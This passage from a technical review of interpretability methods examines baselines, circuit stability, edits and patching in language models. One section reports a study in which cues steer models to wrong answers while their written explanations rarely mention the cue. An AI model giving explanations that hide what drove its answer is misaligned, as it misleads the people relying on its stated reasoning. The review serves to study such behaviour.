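Twenty random networks are too few to show that BERT's training added nothing about sentiment. If a trained layer beats all 20, its p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, so no layer could have passed, however large its lead. Even without the correction, a layer would have to beat all 20 networks to pass, so one lucky network would be enough to make it fail. The paper also reports that the trained layers' advantage over random networks grew clearly toward the later layers, which suggests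 that training did add something. The experiment is still good evidence that beating chance is too low a standard.

The revision of November 2026 uses 100 random networks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099. This is still too high for a Bonferroni correction, which would need at least 239 networks. The maximum test needs far fewer. For this test, the researcher would express each layer's score relative to the random networks' average and spread at that layer, record each network's highest value, and compare the trained network's highest value with those of the random networks. Even 20 random networks could give a p-value of 0.048 that already accounts for the search across layers.

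The paper's appendix repeats the test for parts of speech, using 500 sentences and one probe per layer that labels individual tokens. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier studies. But a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity, so the input can account for much of a score far above the majority baseline. The researchers regard the trained model's gain over the random network as the quantity of interest.

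They also used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomized the layers 100 times but kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After a pass through all the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the vectors, and by the end of the network their score was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random layers. The trained layers appear to add geographical information, but most of the information the probe uses is present before the first layer.

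In Wu and colleagues' audit, probes similarly could no longer predict cities' coordinates after the researchers shuffled the coordinates. This shows that the information is real, but not whether the layers computed it or the word vectors supplied it.

### When a random network is the wrong baseline

A trained layer and an untrained network can reach similar scores in different ways, so a small difference between them doesn't prove that the layer has learned nothing. A probe for parts of speech was only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layers, but the probe on the untrained layers could identify words much more easily, as its control accuracy shows. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the trained layer must have reached similar accuracy by using properties that emerged in training.

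Whether a random network is the right comparison also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to flag unfavorable reviews needs an accurate probe, whether the information came from the words or from training, although a word list might work as well and take less compute. To support the claim that BERT computes sentiment in its tenth layer, a probe on that layer has to do better than a probe on a random network, and preferably better than probes on the earlier layers.

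Probes on an untrained network score close to chance when they can't read the answer directly from the input. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), small transformers had to follow a chain of links from one node to another, so finding the answer took several steps. Probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance (1/16) at every layer and step. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at or below 0.19, a higher limit, so the untrained network isn't always the stricter control. For such a task, a high score is already good evidence that training produced the information.

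### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Random weights are less useful for judging a circuit, because an untrained network usually has no behavior for the circuit to reproduce. Shi and colleagues instead compared known circuits with random circuits from the same trained model. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size, and drew 100 of them for each comparison. They tested sufficiency by checking whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random ones. To pass at the 5% level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 drawn.

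Two circuits in GPT-2 small passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. One identifies indirect objects, and the other completes a year so that it comes after an earlier one. Two circuits from much smaller transformers passed against random circuits with 30% of the connections. A random circuit can be very large and still lack a connection that the task requires, so the chosen circuits weren't arbitrary.

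The results were less clear when Shi and colleagues removed the circuits and measured the damage. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, including the circuit under test, the difference was not always significant. When they replaced activations with those from similar prompts, removing either of the two circuits in GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

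Beating random circuits also doesn't mean that every part of a circuit is needed. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the year circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. To decide whether a connection was unnecessary, they compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a connection from a random path they had added. Neither GPT-2 circuit passed this test, or the stricter tests of whether a circuit matches the full model and contains all the relevant information. The hand-built circuits did pass these tests, so passing them is possible.

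The same approach works for a range of layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) ablated a concept's direction in its chosen layers and in random windows of the same width. Ablation worked better in the chosen layers in 169 of 221 combinations of model and concept, with a median effect 1.68 times as large. The paper notes that the 17 concepts tested in each model are related, so the 221 results are not fully independent.

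### The top 24 of 476 components

A random control is fairer if it matches the selected components in layer and type, since a model may depend more on its early layers or its feed-forward blocks on any task. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used such a control to study whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts contained a cue naming a wrong option, for example as an expert's conclusion. In the three main models, the cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, although the models' explanations rarely mentioned it.

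Eftekharizadeh ranked 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B by how much of the cue's effect each one carried. While the model produced its answer, the top 24 together recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random sets matched for layer and type. While it produced its explanation, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much as matched sets. Someone who saw only these two ratios would probably report that the effect was localized in both cases.

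Before checking the explanation result on an independent set of prompts, Eftekharizadeh decided that the ratio had to be at least 2 and the effect at least twice its standard deviation. The ratio fell to 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its standard deviation, so Eftekharizadeh accepted the localization for the answer but not for the explanation.

Comparing the top-scoring components with random ones doesn't correct for selection bias, because nobody chose the random ones for scoring well. Suppose all 476 components have the same true effect, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of half that effect. If the effects add up, the top 24 will appear to have about twice the effect of a random 24 when both sets are tested on the prompts used for the ranking. On new prompts, the two sets will have about the same effect. A convincing comparison therefore needs fresh data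 as well as matched components.

The localization for the answer is also limited, because it came from 35 prompts with a different kind of cue and depended on measuring the effect at a single position in the text. When Eftekharizadeh measured it over the whole sequence, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. Matching the random components for layer and type also doesn't rule out that the top components are important for producing any fluent text. Ruling that out would require random components matched for general importance.

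Another experiment in the study shows how much the choice of null model can matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that identified which option the cue named, and erased it from the activations. This shifted the model's next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation by about 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. In all three repetitions, the effect was larger than that of random directions with realistic geometry. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, with edits of similar size. This control isn't perfect, because the scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together. Still, most of the small effect apparently didn't depend on which option the cue named, and comparing it only with random directions would not have shown this.

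### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a finding that beats every suitable null model may be only one of several that fit the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing false findings from random networks "a low bar" for this reason. It illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1:

A = X

B = X

output = 1 if A or B is 1, and otherwise 0.

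A researcher who keeps A and sets B to zero gets the right output for every input, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. The circuits {B} and {A, B} are too, so testing more prompts can't distinguish the three. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but doesn't decide between {A} and {B}. Two researchers could therefore report different locations for the same behavior, even though both circuits score perfectly and neither researcher made a statistical error.

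Intervening on single components distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit {B} still gives 0, which rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The interventions to try are obvious in this example. In a large network, the backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, and the paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem.

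When the evidence can't distinguish between explanations, the paper recommends reporting all those that fit. In response to the objection that better interpretability methods will solve the problem, it argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on how the claim is worded. In the tiny network, A is sufficient for the behavior, and a faithful circuit is good evidence of that. But it would be wrong to claim that the behavior depends on A alone, because removing A changes nothing while B is intact.

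## Testing a location by editing it

Researchers often support a localization claim by editing the location. For example, if truthfulness arises in certain attention heads, then pushing those heads toward truth should make the model more truthful, and researchers count it as evidence when it does. Unlike a probe, an edit changes what the model does, so this evidence seems stronger. But an edit can succeed at a place where the behavior doesn't normally arise, and the test can be circular even on new prompts.

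### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to stop language models from repeating common misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Record every attention head's output at the last token of each pair.
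2. Train a probe at each head to separate true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data.
3. At each of the top heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true answers.
4. While the model writes, add this direction to the head's output at every token.

The edit at one head is

new output = output + α × σ × direction,

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction, and α is a strength that the researcher chooses.

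Li and colleagues scored answers by multiplying a rating for truthfulness by a rating for informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by always replying "I have no comment". In Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, the edit raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% on held-out questions. In LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was made from, editing the selected heads gave 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for editing every head and 30.5% for no edit. They make no claim about how the edit works inside the model, but they conclude that a small set of heads seems to play an outsized role in truthfulness.

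### An edit built from the statistics that chose the location

The held-out questions give a fair estimate of how well the edit works, but the edit is still not a fair test of the location, because the researchers chose the heads and built the edit from the same activations. A probe does well at a head whose outputs differ clearly between true and false answers, and at that head the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers is also a reliable direction for the edit. At most other heads this difference is largely noise, so a random head receives a worse edit than a selected one.

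Suppose a head's output has 128 entries with independent noise, and a researcher estimates the direction from 100 true and 100 false answers. If the two groups' real averages are two standard deviations apart, the estimated direction will have a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the real one. If they are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the similarity will be only about 0.12. An edit along this second direction will probably fail, but that would be weak evidence about whether a better edit at that head could work. Testing on new prompts won't help, because the estimated direction is just as inaccurate on any prompt.

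### The best edit for each location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the choice of location separately from the quality of the edit. They repeated the experiment in Alpaca-7B, using probe accuracy to select 16 of its 1,024 heads. With the standard edit, these heads did far better than 16 random draws of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. The usual comparison with random components therefore supported the selected heads as the location.

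They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. For this they paired a truthful and a false answer to the same question, and minimized

loss = [ln(r_true / r_false) − 1/(2τ)]²,

where r is the edited model's probability of an answer divided by the original model's. This makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one by a set amount, which depends on τ. Because the loss rises again beyond that amount, training has no reason to push the model further from its original behavior.

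To confine the edit to chosen heads, they used a rank-1 weight update, a change to a matrix that two vectors fully describe. In each layer, a matrix W carries the heads' combined outputs, o, into the residual stream. The update adds

(a · o) × Wb

to the stream, where training sets the vectors a and b. The vector b corresponds to Li and colleagues' direction, and a · o is a strength that varies from token to token. Each stretch of b belongs to one head, so Wang and Veitch set b to zero for every head outside the chosen set.

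With these edits, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing all 1,024 heads the same way, which gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness. But the same random sets that had done poorly under the standard edit often did as well as the selected heads.

Using 16 heads may give the training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Five of these edits worked as well as the update to all heads, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. Because several heads work, none of them can be the single location of truthfulness. If the 24 are typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 430.

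However, the edits are less local than they sound. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, they restricted b but not a, so the strength of an edit that writes through one head can still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Some of those outputs may carry the information that the chosen head lacks. Restricting a as well would show how much the edits rely on the other heads.

The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure whether the model gives a truthful answer a higher probability than the false answers on a fixed list. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect how the model rates answers it is given more than they affect what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

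Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, found a similar advantage with another kind of trained edit, which adds a fixed vector to 3% of a model's heads. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B scored 28.4% without an edit, 46.6% with edits at random heads and 57.1% with edits at heads chosen by Li and colleagues' method. In the two other models, random and chosen heads differed by only about two points. Over three models and three tasks, scores averaged 38.5% without edits, 69.4% with random heads and 71.9% with probe-selected heads, so editing random heads produced over nine tenths of the improvement seen with probe-selected heads.

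### Installing a behavior or finding it

A defender of the selected heads could reply that Wang and Veitch ran a different experiment from Li and colleagues, who took their direction from differences already present in the model's activations. Wang and Veitch trained their edit on thousands of answer pairs, and training may install a behavior instead of revealing where it normally arises. Every head adds to the residual stream, which all later layers read, so a trained signal from almost any head might steer those layers toward truthful answers. Success at random heads would then show that this model is easy to control from many places, but the selected heads could still matter when nobody is editing the model.

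This reply is correct about ordinary processing, which the optimized edits don't measure. But if an edit can succeed at a head where truthfulness doesn't normally arise, then success at a selected head is not evidence that truthfulness arises there. The standard edit has the same weakness, since it also adds a signal that the model did not produce. A claim about ordinary processing needs a different experiment, such as removing the selected heads from the unedited model and checking whether it becomes less truthful than when matched heads are removed.

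Some claims about the 16 heads survive all this:

| Claim | Standing after the experiment |
|---|---|
| Their outputs differ between true and false answers | Stands, because of the probes |
| The standard edit works better there than at random heads | Stands |
| Editing them can make the model more truthful | Stands, but holds for many other heads |
| The unedited model relies on them to be truthful | Untested |
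| They are the one place from which to control truthfulness | False for this model and dataset |

Wang and Veitch add that one can't monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, since changes elsewhere can alter the behavior. That is a good reason for caution if someone later trains or edits the model. A probe at those heads might still work on the unaltered model, and one could test this on held-out answers.

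### Where a model carries a fact and where to edit it

Researchers had encountered a similar problem with facts. An editing method called ROME changes a fact by altering the weights of one feed-forward layer. For example, it can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its designers chose the layer using causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore method from the "Space Needle" experiment.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared two quantities:

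tracing effect = (p_restored − p_scrambled) / (p_normal − p_scrambled)

edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The tracing effect uses the model's probability for the true answer, and edit success uses its probability for the new, false one. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

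ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer's failures probably account for much of the 94.7%. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model produce the true answer from a scrambled subject. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

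They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing can correctly locate where a model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it, and a successful edit would not confirm the tracing result.

Later studies support the separation but find tracing somewhat more useful. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing one fixed layer per model works nearly as well for most facts as editing the best layer for each fact, and that a researcher can find this layer using separate data. Layers chosen by causal tracing did better than random ones, but usually a little worse than layers chosen from the model's gradients. Even edits to random layers produced the new answer 82% to 96% of the time on one dataset, depending on the model,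 compared with 95% to 99% for the gradient method.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It compared average results across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues had compared individual facts. The rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localization methods, one of which switched off feed-forward blocks, agreed closely with tracing in both models. Agreement between localization methods therefore doesn't ensure that they identify the best layer to edit.

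The traced layer can also depend on how the sentence is worded. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for one phrasing, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. A few examples can't show how common this is, but a researcher who traced only one phrasing would have had no reason to doubt the result.

### Facts planted in known weights

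None of these studies could check whether a location was correct, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls it circular to grade one localization method with another, since this only measures whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues instead chose where to store the information before training. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, divided the people into six groups, and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

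They then tested methods for removing information from a model. Existing methods stopped the models from outputting the details, but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the details much more thoroughly and resisted the attacks. Location can therefore matter for an edit, at least when the aim is to remove information and not just to change the answer. Testing only the answers may not reveal the difference. But the researchers planted the facts in scattered weights picked at random, so the result doesn't show how concentrated facts are after ordinary training.

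### Heads that matter but don't carry the task

A more demanding test moves a component's activation into a different prompt. If a head carries the instruction "add", then copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this test on heads that had already passed three others:

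- Removing the head damages the task.
- A probe can read the task from its output.
- Restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.

The clearest case involved arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. As a control, copying the output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised that log-probability by 1.338, so the head was moving something about the context in general, not the instruction to add. Without the control, the first increase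 would have looked like a successful transfer.

None of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke tested this way, in three models, transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, and a failed transfer is weak evidence that a head doesn't carry the instruction, because the target prompt still specifies subtraction and other heads can still read that instruction. In Quirke's check on the method, a direction known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. A head could therefore contribute to choosing the operation without being able to override the rest of the model.

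### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Even the basic measure of a component's importance depends on what the other components are doing. A researcher can patch a head in two directions, either by putting its activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run or by putting its normal activation into a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two results differ by an interaction effect. If Y(rest, head) is the model's output with the rest of the model and the head each in a normal or corrupted state, then

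effect of corrupting = Y(normal, normal) − Y(normal, corrupted)

effect of restoring = Y(corrupted, normal) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring.

In the tiny network that outputs 1 if A or B is 1, corrupting A and restoring A give different results. Take X = 1 as the normal input and X = 0 as the corrupted one. Corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still produces the output, so A looks useless. Restoring A alone has the full effect of 1, so A looks sufficient. The interaction is −1. If the network required both A and B, corrupting A alone would have the full effect and restoring it alone would have none.

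Real heads behave similarly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using corrupted prompts in which no name appears twice, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right name over the wrong one. One head that copies the right name into the answer had the largest restoring effect, 2.575, but its corrupting effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Four backup heads that do similar work ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring effect, but between 15th and 128th by corrupting effect.

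Ranking heads by the restoring effect causes the opposite error. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by the corrupting effect, but only one of them does by the restoring effect. The other eight contribute little unless the heads that use their information are also working normally. In GPT-2 medium, the two rankings of heads for this task had a correlation of only 0.15.

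The same dependence can make removing a circuit misleading, because the damage partly reflects what the remaining heads do without it. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model toward the wrong name when it isn't. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed connections from this circuit.

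Measuring the interaction takes only one more patched run per head and prompt. A researcher can also shrink the interaction by choosing corrupted prompts that closely resemble the normal ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, the correlation between the two rankings for GPT-2 small rose from 0.51 to 0.92. But the corrupted prompts then contained a repeated name, as the normal ones did, and four of the heads that detect the repetition fell out of the top 26.

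## Repeating the analysis with other data, settings and models

The most important heads in GPT-2 small depend on whether a researcher corrupts or restores them, and on how closely the corrupted prompts resemble the normal ones. A single analysis can't show how much of a reported location comes from such choices, or from the particular prompts in the dataset. Repeating the analysis can, but each kind of repetition tests something different:

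| What the researcher changes | What the claim gains if the location stays the same |
|---|---|
| The sample, by redrawing from the same prompts | It doesn't depend on a few of the prompts |
| The prompts, within the same templates | It holds for prompts of that kind |
| The templates | It holds for the behavior in other wordings |
| The settings | It doesn't depend on one way of analyzing the data |
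| The training run | It holds for more than one set of weights |
| The model | It holds for other sizes or designs |

### Resampling the prompts

The easiest way to repeat the analysis is the bootstrap, which needs no new data. From a dataset of n prompts, the researcher draws n at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of location, on many such resamples. For a probe, the result could be a count of how often each layer scored highest. Copies of a prompt have to stay on the same side of any train-test split, or the probe will be trained on prompts that are also in the test set.

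For circuits, researchers usually compare the resamples by the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. Méloux and colleagues computed it for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 resamples each time. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. The average rose to 0.79 when they used freshly generated datasets instead, and to 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

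The paraphrase average leaves out one of the tasks, so it isn't quite comparable with the other two averages. These are the five combinations of model and task with all three results. In the year task, the model must complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
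| Llama, indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than replacing them with new ones, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same across prompts, but fresh datasets have sampling noise too. Resamples of 500 prompts vary around the original 500 about as much as fresh sets of 500 vary around the whole population, so the two methods should give similar overlaps between circuits.

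The bootstrap can look worse if the fresh datasets are larger than the original, or more uniform because a program wrote them from a few templates. It can also look worse if the original dataset yields smaller circuits, because each changed connection then lowers the index more. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers it from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. Some such difference between the datasets probably affected the results here. Under the bootstrap, the Llama circuits for indirect objects disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the fresh datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause so large a difference.

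Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of their eight combinations, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, met this standard under the bootstrap. Every resample for that combination gave the same circuit.

The standard's main weakness is that the index depends on circuit size. Two circuits of k connections, chosen at random from a model's N connections, have an expected index of about k/(2N − k). If each contains 90% of the connections, the expected index is about 0.82, so random circuits would pass. A small circuit can fail because one or two connections near the cutoff differ, and these count as much as the strongest ones. A high index also doesn't show that the circuit is right, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the same connections would score 1. Researchers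 can make the index more informative by also reporting its expected value for random circuits of the same size and how often each connection appears.

Some of the instability comes from the approximations that researchers use to score connections quickly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a change to one of the most common, EAP-IG. It moves the input in K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to an activation:

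usual score = (total change in the activation / K) × sum of the sensitivities

new score = sum over steps of (sensitivity × change in the activation during that step).

The usual score gives every step the same weight, even when the activation hardly changes. To compare it with a new score, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and used each score to find a circuit on each set. The new score's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as the usual score's did, and were similarly faithful.

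### New prompts and new wording

A circuit that is stable for one kind of prompt may still fail on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as reading which object is in which box and then naming the object in a given box. The variants changed the complexity, grammar or subject matter but not the task. The researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from related ones. The circuits contained 5% of the model's connections. On their faithfulness scale, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

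In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred, meaning that each did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in seven neither did. In the clearest example, from Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

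These counts probably exaggerate how often the model uses different mechanisms. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit fell short by more than the noise in the test prompts. This limit doesn't allow for the somewhat different score that a second circuit found for the same variant would get. The box task also supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, while all nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways.

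The overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor guide to whether the circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Researchers therefore need to run a circuit on the new prompts instead of inferring its performance from its connections.

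A circuit found on a mixture of all the variants can have high faithfulness even if the model handles the variants in different ways. Rai and colleagues mixed additions and box questions in equal parts and found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on additions. About 70% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to only one of the two separate circuits.

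Mixing templates may also explain why paraphrasing changed the circuits so little in Méloux and colleagues' experiment, even though Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the template could change them almost completely. Wu, Tonin and Cevher computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups of templates and overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the average circuit can stay much the same even though few single prompts use all of it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can word a task in endless ways. Their results support caution about untested wordings, but a few distinct circuits could still cover most of the wordings people actually use.

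The same problem affects single components. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a learned feature that seemed important for indirect object identification on average, but was involved only when the two names came in one of the two possible orders. Reporting the effect separately for each template would have shown this without any new data.

### Changing the settings

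Mahale ran the 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small to test whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale planned to combine seven ways of scoring connections with various ways of corrupting prompts and replacing activations, four output measures, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. The 15,840 combinations exclude one scoring method, which crashed on every run.

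The same program turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a statement about where the behavior was and how widely it was spread. The most common statement (41%) placed the behavior in many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) placed it in a few components, mainly in late layers. Two combinations of choices picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the output measure lowered this to 59%, while fixing any other single choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points.

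The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the 27% disagreement about layers that remained at equal size is largely an average of high rates among smaller circuits and low rates among the largest. At every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements about layers, including 45% at ten connections. At 10,000 connections, no pairs did, probably because a circuit with nearly a third of the model's connections includes almost every component.

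Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, on 42% of pairs, but only because of the circuits with up to 200 connections. Random circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections agreed more often, because a random selection that large involves nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same statement.

The study covers only one model and one task, and its results mostly reflect one output measure, which lost 0.3% of its combinations while the other three lost between 63% and 78%. The percentages it reports also give every remaining combination equal weight. If most researchers use similar settings, they will disagree less often than those percentages suggest.

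To test how much real researchers disagree, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, in a study published in 2020. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* reports that every team used a different analysis.

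*The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84%, depending on the question. Two teams picked at random would disagree about 47% of the time on a question that 37% of teams answered yes, and about 27% of the time even on the question with 84%.

The teams' underlying results were more alike than their answers. *Go Figure* points out that many teams' full statistical maps, before thresholding, were strongly correlated. Two teams with nearly identical evidence reach opposite answers when a region falls just above one team's threshold and just below the other's. *Go Figure* criticizes most people who cite the study for mentioning only the disagreement.

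Circuit discovery also applies a cutoff to continuous scores, so some of the disagreement in Mahale's grid may have the same cause. Correlating the scores of all 32,491 connections across settings would help show how much. The closest existing evidence comes from Méloux and colleagues, who varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small. Together, their 330 circuits used only 464 different connections. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. A table of these frequencies is more informative than any one of the 330 circuits.

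### Different circuits that may do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits with different connections are often interchangeable, which would make disagreement about connections matter less. The study used a copying task in which a model is given a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and must predict the word that followed them. The words came from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and there was also a mixed condition. With three sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models, the study found 75 circuits.

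The circuits differed a great deal even when the prompts came from the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet when a circuit was tested on another set from its band, it was on average between 99.0% and 101.7% as accurate as on its own set.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the model has special machinery for rare words. To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition, so they weren't specific to it. Makou and colleagues call such misleading differences phantom specialization. In the four larger models, the connections found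 in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorized in training. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing feed-forward blocks damaged only the memorized answers. The circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This was an easy case because the two rules used different types of component.

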